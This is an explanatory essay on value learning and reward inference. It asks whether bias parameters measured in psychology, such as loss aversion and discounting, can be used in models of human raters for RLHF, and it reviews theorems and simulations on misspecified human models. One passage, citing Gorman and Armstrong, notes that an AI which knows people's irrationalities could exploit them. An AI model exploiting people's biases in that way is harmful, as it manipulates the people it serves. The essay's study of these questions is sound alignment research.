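# Can cognitive bias parameters estimated in psychology transfer to models of AI overseers?

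## Why a model of an AI overseer needs numbers for human bias

An AI overseer is a person or another AI model whose judgments help to train, correct or check an AI system. One example is a rater who compares pairs of answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. A user asks the chatbot what to do with $10,000 of savings. Answer A recommends a deposit account that will earn $1,000 over the user's chosen period. Answer B recommends a fund with even odds of gaining $6,000 or losing $3,000, an average gain of $1,500. The rater marks A, and the training data contain the same entry whatever her reason. She may believe that an assistant should keep people's savings safe, in which case the chatbot should learn caution from her. Or the possible $3,000 loss may have influenced her more than she would endorse after working through the figures, in which case the chatbot would learn her mistake.

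Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Its technical form, reward inference, represents what a person wants as a reward function r, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. It estimates r from the person's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, a reward model learns to predict which answers raters pick, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Nobody observes the reward function directly, so an algorithm that infers it from choices needs a human model, an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their behaviour, including their errors.

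Most systems assume the same rule, the noisy-choice model:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the rater picks the better option. If A is better by one unit, the rater picks it 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0. Reward inference uses the same formula to infer rewards from choices. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of 73/27) are about 1, so β times the reward gap must be about 1. A gap of one unit with β = 1 fits, and so does a gap of half a unit with β = 2. This ambiguity does little harm, because rescaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change their ranking.

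A more serious limit of the formula is that the better option is always more likely to be picked when β is above zero, so errors can pull a choice towards 50–50 but never past it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the usual practice of fixing β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise. The paper proposes a lower β wherever bias is likely, so that the reward model gives less weight to suspect choices. But even a low β cannot describe a rater who reliably picks the worse answer.

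A model of that rater needs another term. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as η + β × (reward gap), where η is a default pull towards one option regardless of its value. η is a bias parameter, a number that sets the strength of one systematic error in a human model. For the 73% above, with β still at 1, the size of η determines which answer the chatbot learns to give. If η is 0, answer A is better by one unit. If η is 1, the two answers are equally good. If η is 2, answer B is better by one unit and the chatbot should have learned to recommend the fund.

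More comparisons do not reveal it. Xing proves that any set of rewards can reproduce the observed choice frequencies exactly, given the right set of defaults. The proof also covers β, which may differ from one comparison to the next. Two answers can split raters evenly because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice in the time they have. The standard formula treats both cases as a tie. It also requires log-odds to add up, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 2. Some evidence suggests that real votes violate this rule. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing found cyclic patterns larger than sampling noise, which no single scale of reward can reproduce. Uneven attention would explain them, though pooling votes from people with different tastes can also produce cycles.

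### Three readings of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's rewards and errors cannot both be learned from her behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. They assume that the observer knows her complete policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, which is far more than any real observer knows. They then split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that takes in the reward function and returns behaviour, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. The observer has to recover both parts from the policy.

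The rater's choice of A fits at least three different pairs of rewards and planner. In the first, she is fully rational. Each action she takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair reproduces her behaviour perfectly and implies that marking A is exactly what she wants. In the second, each action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. She still marks A, but she detests what she chooses and always acts against her own preferences. In the third, every outcome has a reward of 0, and her planner ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of her actions. She marks A here too, although she has no values at all.

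These are extreme cases of the general fact that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about corrupted reward signals to this problem. It implies that whatever an AI does on behalf of such a person, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

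Economists and computer scientists already knew of a milder ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple example, in which setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it fits the person's behavior perfectly, even though the true reward may be quite different. Observing people in changed environments can help with that problem, but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. Examining how the person's mind works does not necessarily help either. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Even when we know the machine's whole program, the switch could represent brain surgery that overrides its wishes, release from a tiresome duty, or a change in what it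 enjoys.

The same problem appears in a setting closer to everyday use of AI. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an AI sees only the choices. Suppose the user recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then looks to her like one that succeeds 80% of the time. If all the options are distorted in this way, she makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often, and no method that uses choices alone can do better than guess which of the two users it faces. The AI can sometimes tell them apart by intervening. If it forces an option to fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons the option, whereas a user with confirmation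 bias, who already expects it to succeed and discounts contrary evidence, keeps choosing it. This test can't detect some fixed distortions, because a user who only overlooks some successes sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any reward and planner that together reproduce the rater's behaviour contain a way to compute that behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the computed behaviour into any of the three readings above. Each of the three is therefore about as short as the shortest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reading people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each situation.

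That last step is the weak one, and they label it a conjecture. Even a long program may be the shortest that generates a person's behaviour, and if minds contain something like goals and flawed methods of pursuing them, the sensible reading could be the shortest. The reasoning also seems too broad, because it would equally bar physicists from using simplicity to separate laws of nature from starting conditions. But the sign flip does not depend on the conjecture. Whatever the sensible reading is, reversing both the values and the planner adds only two minus signs, and so small a difference in length is a poor basis for deciding whether a person wants something or its opposite.

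### What psychology can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs assumptions that observed behaviour can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions, since they constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and often agree. Psychology is the obvious place to look for explicit versions. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reviews models of human decisions that engineers could build into autonomous systems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists systematic cognitive biases among the reasons why raters' judgments may be misleading training data for models.

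Laboratory experiments have a major advantage over logs of raters' choices because the experimenter can fix the reward. If participants earn a dollar for each correct answer, their goal is reasonably clear, and the experimenter can measure the planner, meaning how they turn that goal into choices. Researchers can then use the errors measured in the laboratory to model people whose goals are unknown. This works only if people make the same errors in both settings, which few researchers have checked. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, note that researchers have rarely applied the literature on biases to open-ended evaluation of language, which is what most raters of chatbots do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect findings from psychology to make human models more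 accurate, but they also expect all such models to retain some misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed human model and real behaviour), so it also matters how large a mismatch is tolerable.

Experiments also leave open which behaviour is the error. Paying participants for correct answers helps only where a correct answer exists, and how much a person should dread a loss is not that kind of question. Someone who takes maximising expected value as the standard will count the rater's caution about the fund as a mistake, while someone who thinks dread is part of the harm of a loss will count it as a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a long dispute over whether expected utility, the textbook standard of rational choice, is the right one. Ordinary people disagree too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants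 gave different answers about what was rational in a well-known choice problem, and some reversed themselves after hearing an argument.

Bias is also harder to identify when people's requests change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. A psychologist can measure how often people like Alice reverse themselves, but this doesn't settle whether the second request is a lapse or a change of mind. That depends on which of Alice's requests we treat as authoritative.

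Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. They add that an AI with accurate knowledge of people's irrationalities is better able to exploit them, so accurate bias estimates also carry a risk.

### Why an effect size is not a bias parameter

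Suppose a developer has decided that some influence on raters is an error and wants to know how large it is. The psychological literature mostly reports effect sizes, which measure the difference between experimental conditions. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Say one group of raters sees an irrelevant high number before scoring an answer, and another group sees a low one. If their average scores are 6.5 and 5.5 out of ten, with a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5. If the raters were more alike and the standard deviation were 1, the same one-point shift would give a d of 1. So d depends partly on how much participants differ from one another, and the noisy-choice formula has no term for that variation.

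A textbook conversion multiplies d by π/√3, about 1.8, to get a shift in log-odds. A d of 0.5 becomes 0.9, enough to turn an even split between two answers into 71 to 29. To use 0.9 as η, the developer must assume that scores follow a logistic distribution (a bell-like curve), that the spread between people can stand in for the noise in one person's choices, that a shift in scores carries over to choices between pairs, and that everyone shifts equally. The last assumption could easily be false. If half the raters moved by two points and the other half did not move, d would be almost the same as if everyone had moved by one point, and 0.9 would be wrong for every rater.

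A bias parameter is defined as part of an equation. In prospect theory, a model of risky choice, the loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. If we ignore the theory's other parts and set λ = 2 in the savings example, the fund is worth half of $6,000 minus half of twice $3,000, which is zero, so even a rater who cares only about money prefers the account and its $1,000. At λ = 1.2, the fund is worth $1,200 to her and she prefers it. Her preference switches at λ = 1.33. A developer who regards loss aversion as an error and trusts the figure of 2 can therefore attribute her choice of A to bias, without supposing that she values safety. If the developer trusts 1.2 instead, the same choice is evidence that she values safety or made a random error.

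### Averages, new settings and methods of measurement

The precision of a result pooled from many studies can mislead. Results often vary between studies by more than chance in sampling would produce, because the true size of the effect differs with the participants, materials or tasks. Statisticians call this heterogeneity. Armstrong and Mindermann give a small example when they ask why anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

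Suppose a meta-analysis finds a pooled average d of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, while the true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study should fall, also includes the variation between studies. It is 0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.3² + 0.05²), or roughly −0.1 to 1.1, so the true effect in the next study could be double the average or zero. Running more studies narrows the confidence interval but barely changes the prediction interval. The prediction interval is the one that applies to an AI company hiring raters, and only if its task resembles those in the pooled studies. If the task is of a new kind, even the prediction interval may be too narrow.

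A measured preference can also depend on the method used to measure it, which violates an assumption called procedure invariance. In a well-known example, many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet set a higher selling price on the large one. A bias parameter estimated from prices may therefore be wrong for most raters, because they choose between two options instead of setting prices.

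### Four levels of transfer

The direction of a bias may be all that carries over from a psychology experiment to an overseer. For example, raters might tend to avoid possible losses, as laboratory participants do. A developer who knows only this can test for the bias but has no basis for correcting it. If the mathematical form also carries over, the same equation, such as one that multiplies losses by a constant, describes both groups. The developer can then estimate the constant from overseers' own choices.

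A stronger claim is that the population average transfers, meaning that the published number itself, such as a λ of 2, holds for overseers as a group. Developers could then adjust pooled ratings without measuring anybody. The strongest claim is that an individual's value transfers, so that a number measured for a person in one task still describes her when she judges an AI's work. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether anyone can quantify a bias for a single individual rather than a sample, and an average can't replace individual values. If half of a company's raters have a λ of 1 and the other half a λ of 3, the average is 2. Judging by money alone, the first half would recommend the fund and the second half the account, and a correction based on 2 would be too large for the first half and too small for the second.

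## How wrong a bias parameter can be before the inferred values go wrong

No published bias estimate will fit a group of overseers exactly, so a developer who borrows one needs to know how much error value learning can tolerate. Researchers have studied this with theorems and with simulated people whose rewards and biases they choose. The simulation results are fairly encouraging. The theorems lead to opposite conclusions, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about which reward functions are possible.

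### Simulated people with one bias each

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, the standard description of ideal planning. A person moves through a set of states, such as squares on a board. In each state s she picks an action a, which leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a) and brings a reward r. The value V of a state is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [r + γV(s′)],

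where the sum runs over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In words, a state is worth what the best action brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over chance. A computer solves the equation by guessing every V and applying the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. Chan and colleagues turned each bias into a change to one part of this formula.

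| Bias | Change to the equation | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A weighted average that favours better actions replaces the maximum | β; rational as β grows without limit |
| Illusion of control | The person raises each probability to the power n, then rescales | n; rational at 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | The person inflates the probability of good (or bad) outcomes | ω; rational at 0 |
| Prospect bias | A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), an equal loss as −c × log(1 + r) | c; no fully rational value |
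| Extremal | The person cares about the best single moment instead of the total | α; no fully rational value |
| Low discount factor | γ is smaller than it should be | γ; rational at the true value |
| Short horizon | The person ignores everything more than h steps away | h; rational as h grows without limit |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The weight of future rewards falls steeply at first, then slowly | k; no discounting at 0 |

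They simulated these people because nobody can assign a real person a single bias or know that person's true reward well enough to score an inference against it. The main tests used 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. The reward depended on three numbers with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. An algorithm observed up to 30 of the simulated person's actions and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. Its score, the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true candidate, so lower is better. An algorithm that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

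When the algorithm applied the noisy-choice model, with β = 10, to people who had some other bias, its inferences could be worse than the probabilities it started with. For example, in a gridworld, a small board with rewards and holes, one reward lies near the bottom and another at the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead never considers the top reward and walks to the bottom one. The noisy-choice model doesn't account for short planning horizons, so the algorithm infers that she values the bottom reward at least nearly as much as the top one, even if she would much prefer the top one.

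Part of the damage comes from setting β = 10, which assumes a person who rarely errs, so the algorithm draws strong conclusions from every step. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β, which would have limited the harm but would not have revealed what the short-sighted person wanted.

The algorithm did much better when it had the right kind of bias and only the number was wrong. In many but not all cases, it still beat the noisy model. It also beat that model when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor for someone who really planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. So the mathematical form of a bias can be useful even when the average borrowed from psychology is wrong. Chan and colleagues give no general limit on how wrong it can be, and real people, unlike their simulated ones, have several biases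 at once.

With the correct model, a biased person can even reveal more about her values than a rational one. Suppose one option is worth θ and the other nothing. A rational person always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 10. A noisy person takes it more often the larger θ is, so how often she takes it reveals θ. In a similar example, a simulated driver merged between two cars, and an algorithm had to infer which of four weights she put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four weights, and the algorithm's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 (ln 4) of a blind guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This reduced the log loss to 0.690, equivalent to putting 50% on the right answer instead of 25%. The task varied only the planning horizon, so it provides no evidence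 about other biases.

In the random problems, prospect bias was the only type with no setting at which a correctly modelled person was more informative than a rational one. A developer who gets a loss-aversion parameter exactly right should therefore not expect to learn more than they would from a rational person, as they sometimes can with other biases. However, the test does not isolate loss aversion, because the curve that Chan and colleagues used also compresses large gains and losses, even at c = 1, where losses and gains weigh the same.

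### A guarantee that depends on the shape of the human model

Simulations cannot rule out that a small error ruins the inference in some untested case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measure the mismatch between model and person by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability under the model, averaged over what the person actually does. For example, a rater who faces two equally good answers, A and B, and has a default pull of η = 1 towards A picks A 73% of the time, while the plain noisy-choice model predicts 50%. A perfect model would have a divergence of 0, and this one has a divergence of 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11.

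Their first theorem is discouraging. It applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model, any set of observations and any ε > 0, however small. For each such combination there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward, and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × max ‖θ − θ′‖².

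Here θ* is the list of numbers that defines her true reward, θ̃ is the list the algorithm infers, and the maximum is the largest squared distance between any two candidates. So the inferred reward can be about as wrong as the range of candidates allows.

To illustrate the proof, Hong and colleagues describe a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. Her true reward favours low numbers, but she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the only observation is a choice from that interval, the algorithm infers that she likes high numbers. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so her overall behaviour can stay very close to the model. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the observations would have to fall exactly where she departs from the model. The theorem also does not cover a rater who picks one of two answers, because the proof relies on confining the error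 to a tiny part of a continuous range of actions.

Their second theorem is a guarantee, and it requires strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, drawn as a curve against the reward parameters, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some constant c > 0. Then, on average over the data sets that the person might produce,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

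where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states she visits. The bound is linear, so halving the mismatch halves the largest possible squared error. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. That sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a board of nine squares on which moving up is the best action when θ is low or high and not when it is in between.

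Even where the condition holds, the bound can be too loose to be useful. The rater with the default pull is an example, if β is 1 and the reward gap between two answers can lie anywhere from −3 to 3. For the noisy-choice formula, the bend in the curve is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. It is smallest when the choice is most lopsided, here at a gap of 3 plus a pull of 1, where p = 0.982 and so c = 0.018. With D = 0.11, the theorem's bound on the squared error is about 12. The actual squared error is 1, because the algorithm infers a gap of 1 when the true gap is 0. Every candidate is within 3 of the truth, a squared error of at most 9, so the bound rules out none of them.

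The same is true of a result about discounting. Hong and colleagues show that if the person's discount factor is γ* and the assumed one is γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on D is 500. These theorems give a reason to expect that better human models yield better rewards, but a developer can't read a tolerance off them.

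The experiments provide more of the evidence. In three gridworlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a dangerous path to a goal worth more. Short-sighted people stopped too soon, and people who underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the goal too often. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

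Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten real people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm inferred the position of the landing pad from this kind of play. Its model of the player was near-perfect at first, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitated human play. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model made it badly wrong.

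This evidence from real behaviour is encouraging, but it tests an easy kind of error. Each step moved the model straight towards the truth, whereas a parameter value taken from another population may be wrong in a different direction. The experiment also merged the ten players into one imitated player, so it doesn't show what happens when an average is used for an individual. And the algorithm had to infer only one unknown, the pad's horizontal position.

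### Why a tiny error in discounting can remove the guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They first object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors, which is by treating two reward functions as lists of numbers and taking the straight-line distance between them. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function a long way without changing any decision. Two reward functions made of very small numbers can also be close together but rank everything in opposite orders.

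Their own measure, STARC, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies (complete plans of action) in the same order. The order stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, if a reward is given earlier and taken back later at a rate that discounting exactly cancels, or if the rewards for an action's possible outcomes change but their average does not. STARC removes the last two kinds of difference by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in those ways. It then scales both to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. A result of 0 means the same order and 1 means the opposite order, while most unrelated pairs come out near 0.5. If the distance is small, acting on the inferred reward can lose only a little true reward, but if it is large, some choice that looks like an improvement under the inferred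 reward loses a lot.

A human model is ε-robust to a given mistake if every reward function that fits the person's behaviour under the model lies within a distance ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's by any amount. The same holds if the assumed dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes, are wrong by any amount for even one action in one state. The theorems cover the perfectly rational model, the noisy one and almost any other with a constant discount factor.

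An example from their appendix, with numbers added, shows why. A person can travel to a destination directly or by way of a stopover. The direct route gives her a reward of 1, each leg of the detour gives 0, and her discount factor is 0.90, so she goes directly. An algorithm inferring her rewards assumes a discount factor of 0.89. Under that assumption, her choice is consistent with her true rewards, but equally consistent with rewards of −178 for the first leg of the detour and +200 for the second, because the second leg is worth 0.89 × 200 = 178 at the start and the two legs cancel. At her real discount factor, the second leg is worth 180 at the start. The detour is then worth 2, more than the direct route, so an AI that planned for her with these rewards would wrongly send her on the detour. More observations of the same choice would not distinguish the two sets of rewards.

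A wrong belief about dynamics creates the same gap. On a slippery board, a step to the right might take the person straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. The average reward for the step is 1 if every outcome earns 1, but also if going straight earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. On a board that isn't slippery, the step always goes straight right, so it earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

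An error in β, by contrast, does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a setting in which the scale does matter, because the model of good behaviour includes some randomness. The harm from a wrong β in that setting is at most proportional to the square of the relative error, so the upper bound is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

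This tolerance holds only if one β applies to every choice. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 unit and the pair is easy to judge, with β = 3, so the log-odds of raters preferring A are 3. Answer C is better than B by 2 units, but that pair is hard to judge, with β = 1, so the log-odds of raters preferring C are only 2. An algorithm that assumes the same β for both pairs ranks A above C, although C is better by 1 unit. Developers can therefore ignore the overall level of β, but they need to know how it varies between comparisons.

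### Worst cases and plausible rewards

The travel example needed payments of −178 and +200 to overturn a preference worth 1. In general, the distortion equals the error in the discount factor times the size of the payment that the algorithm shifts between the legs. With an error of 0.01, the payment has to exceed 100 to change the recommendation. A small error has only a small effect if the developer knows that no leg of a journey is worth more than 10 to anybody. An error of 0.01 can then shift the value of the detour by at most 0.1, and the error has to exceed 0.1 to reverse the advice.

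Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might avoid their negative results, provided that the true reward is among those that remain. They add that if the permitted set contains the true reward 95% of the time, the algorithm always picks from the set when it can, and the human model is robust within the set, then the guarantee holds at least 95% of the time. But in a later, longer article, they argue that assumptions about the person alone are not enough, because for every true reward function there is a distant one that fits her behaviour equally well. Building a preference for small rewards into the algorithm is not enough either, because it gives the right answer for the traveller above but the wrong one for somebody who really loathes the first leg and loves the second.

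Skalse and Abate make an exception for another of their theorems, which concerns tiny errors in the observed behaviour rather than in the discount factor. The theorem shows that no continuous human model is robust to such errors, but its proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, so that a slight change in behaviour reverses their apparent preferences. Skalse and Abate concede that assumptions about the true reward could exclude such people.

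A more recent paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), studies learning from comparisons like those raters make, when the algorithm has only an approximate model of its environment. The algorithm limits rewards by penalising large ones, with a strength ζ. Its error bound is the sum of a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, an error proportional to the model's inaccuracy divided by √ζ, and an error proportional to √ζ from the penalty itself. More comparisons reduce only the statistical error. A heavy penalty distorts the reward, but with almost no penalty, even a slight inaccuracy in the model makes the bound useless, much as in the travel example.

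The limit on rewards also explains most of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. That assumption rules out the ambiguity on which Skalse and Abate's theorems depend. Skalse and Abate object that it is false in most real applications, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds. Both objections are fair, and Hong and colleagues list the two assumptions among their limitations. But their experiments show what happens without the ambiguity, because the algorithm only has to find one landing pad and cannot add rewards elsewhere that would explain the same actions.

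The theorems about discounting and dynamics concern behaviour over several steps, in which actions affect what happens next. They are less of a worry for raters' ordinary work, because a rater who compares two finished answers makes a single choice. They become relevant if she has to judge an AI agent's long sequence of actions, or weigh advice whose benefits arrive at different times. The longer article lists hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory as models that the analysis does not yet cover.

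For a single choice, the effect of a wrong loss-aversion coefficient (λ) is easy to calculate. In the savings example, the fund has an even chance of losing $3,000, so each unit of λ lowers its value to the rater by $1,500. Suppose the developer treats loss aversion as an error and the rater in truth cares only about money. If the assumed λ is too low by 0.1, the developer mistakes $150 of dread for a genuine wish for safety. The fund earns $500 more than the account on average, so λ has to be too low by more than about 0.33 before the chatbot learns to recommend the account. The error in the inferred value grows in proportion to the error in λ and to the size of the possible loss, so a tiny error in λ does not cause a sudden failure. But 0.33 is not a wide margin, and it is even narrower on questions where the better answer is only slightly better.

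### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A developer who distrusts bias parameters taken from psychology could try to learn the bias from the overseers' own behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They modelled a person's planner with a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Since behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from planner, they assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the developer knows the person's true reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

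When the rewards were known, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. When the rewards were unknown, the network first learned to imitate a rational planner, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together. Each task took place on a 14-by-14 grid. The simulated people were rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to one of two forms of hyperbolic discounting, each with and without random noise. The score is the true reward that an ideal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

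| Human model | All 12 types | Rational | Short-sighted | Overconfident | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes rational | 67.0 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes noisy | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 70.7 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Network, learned from a rational start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes rational | 71.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

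On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the network only approximates planning, and this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. When the person was rational, an exact planner reached 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner also beat the learned ones on overconfident and short-sighted people, although it wrongly assumed they were rational. It failed badly only when the person's actions were noisy.

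That seems to conflict with the harm Chan and colleagues found from ignoring systematic biases, but the two studies used different measures. Chan and colleagues scored the probability of the exact reward function, whereas Shah and colleagues scored the reward an AI would get by acting on its estimate. On their boards, the AI only had to find the best square and stay there. They suggest that assuming the person is rational works as long as she eventually reaches that square, even by an odd route. How accurate a human model has to be therefore depends on what the AI will do with the inferred reward.

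Without the rational start, the network that adjusted planner and rewards together earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Such a network cannot distinguish a person who pursues her goals from one who works against them.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers the parameters of biased attention in simulated agents whose rewards are already known, and leaves estimating biases and rewards together to future research. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both for language models that play games. It fits their preferences together with a discount factor, limits on planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional lapses, which requires assumptions about the rules of the game and how the other player behaves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that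 earlier methods treat a person's way of acting as fixed, and studies people who are still learning. Raters who get better at their job are one example, since a bias parameter measured in their first week may no longer describe them in their tenth.

Shah and colleagues worked only with simulated people. They call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, though they think it reasonable for variations of a single task. They expect people's biases to differ between different tasks, because people may use rules of thumb specific to each domain. A developer who measures a bias in a paid experiment, where the reward is known, and then applies it to the rating of chatbot answers is making the same assumption about tasks that are much less alike.

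## Loss aversion: from 2.25 to a spread of estimates

In the savings example, an error of about 0.33 in the loss-aversion coefficient λ was enough to change what the chatbot learned. The best-known published averages of λ differ by more than that, and the values for individual people differ even more.

### Where 2.25 comes from

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, assumes that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, often their present position, and not by the total wealth it leaves them with. The value of a change x from the reference point is

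v(x) = x^α if x is a gain, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α if x is a loss.

When α is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. In the theory, people also distort probabilities, but this makes little difference when a gain and a loss are equally likely, as in most of the gambles below.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129, so a person would accept a 50-50 bet that could lose her $100 only if she could win at least about $251.

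According to *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the 2.25 is the median estimate for 25 graduate students from elite universities on the American west coast. The students chose between lotteries in three sessions, and their choices didn't affect what they earned. Tversky and Kahneman reported neither a mean nor any measure of how much the students differed. Economists nevertheless used 2.25 in simulations of financial markets for the next three decades. Nicholas Barberis and his co-authors, who had done so repeatedly, conceded in 2020 that the estimates were almost 30 years old and came from a small number of people.

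AI researchers have used parameters from the same study. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) simulated a gambler who has just won or lost $5 and may bet another $5, at odds that are even or favour the winner. One version of the gambler had Tversky and Kahneman's estimated parameters. Another learned to imitate answers from the language model GPT-4. Both versions behaved similarly, avoiding risk after a win and seeking it after a loss.

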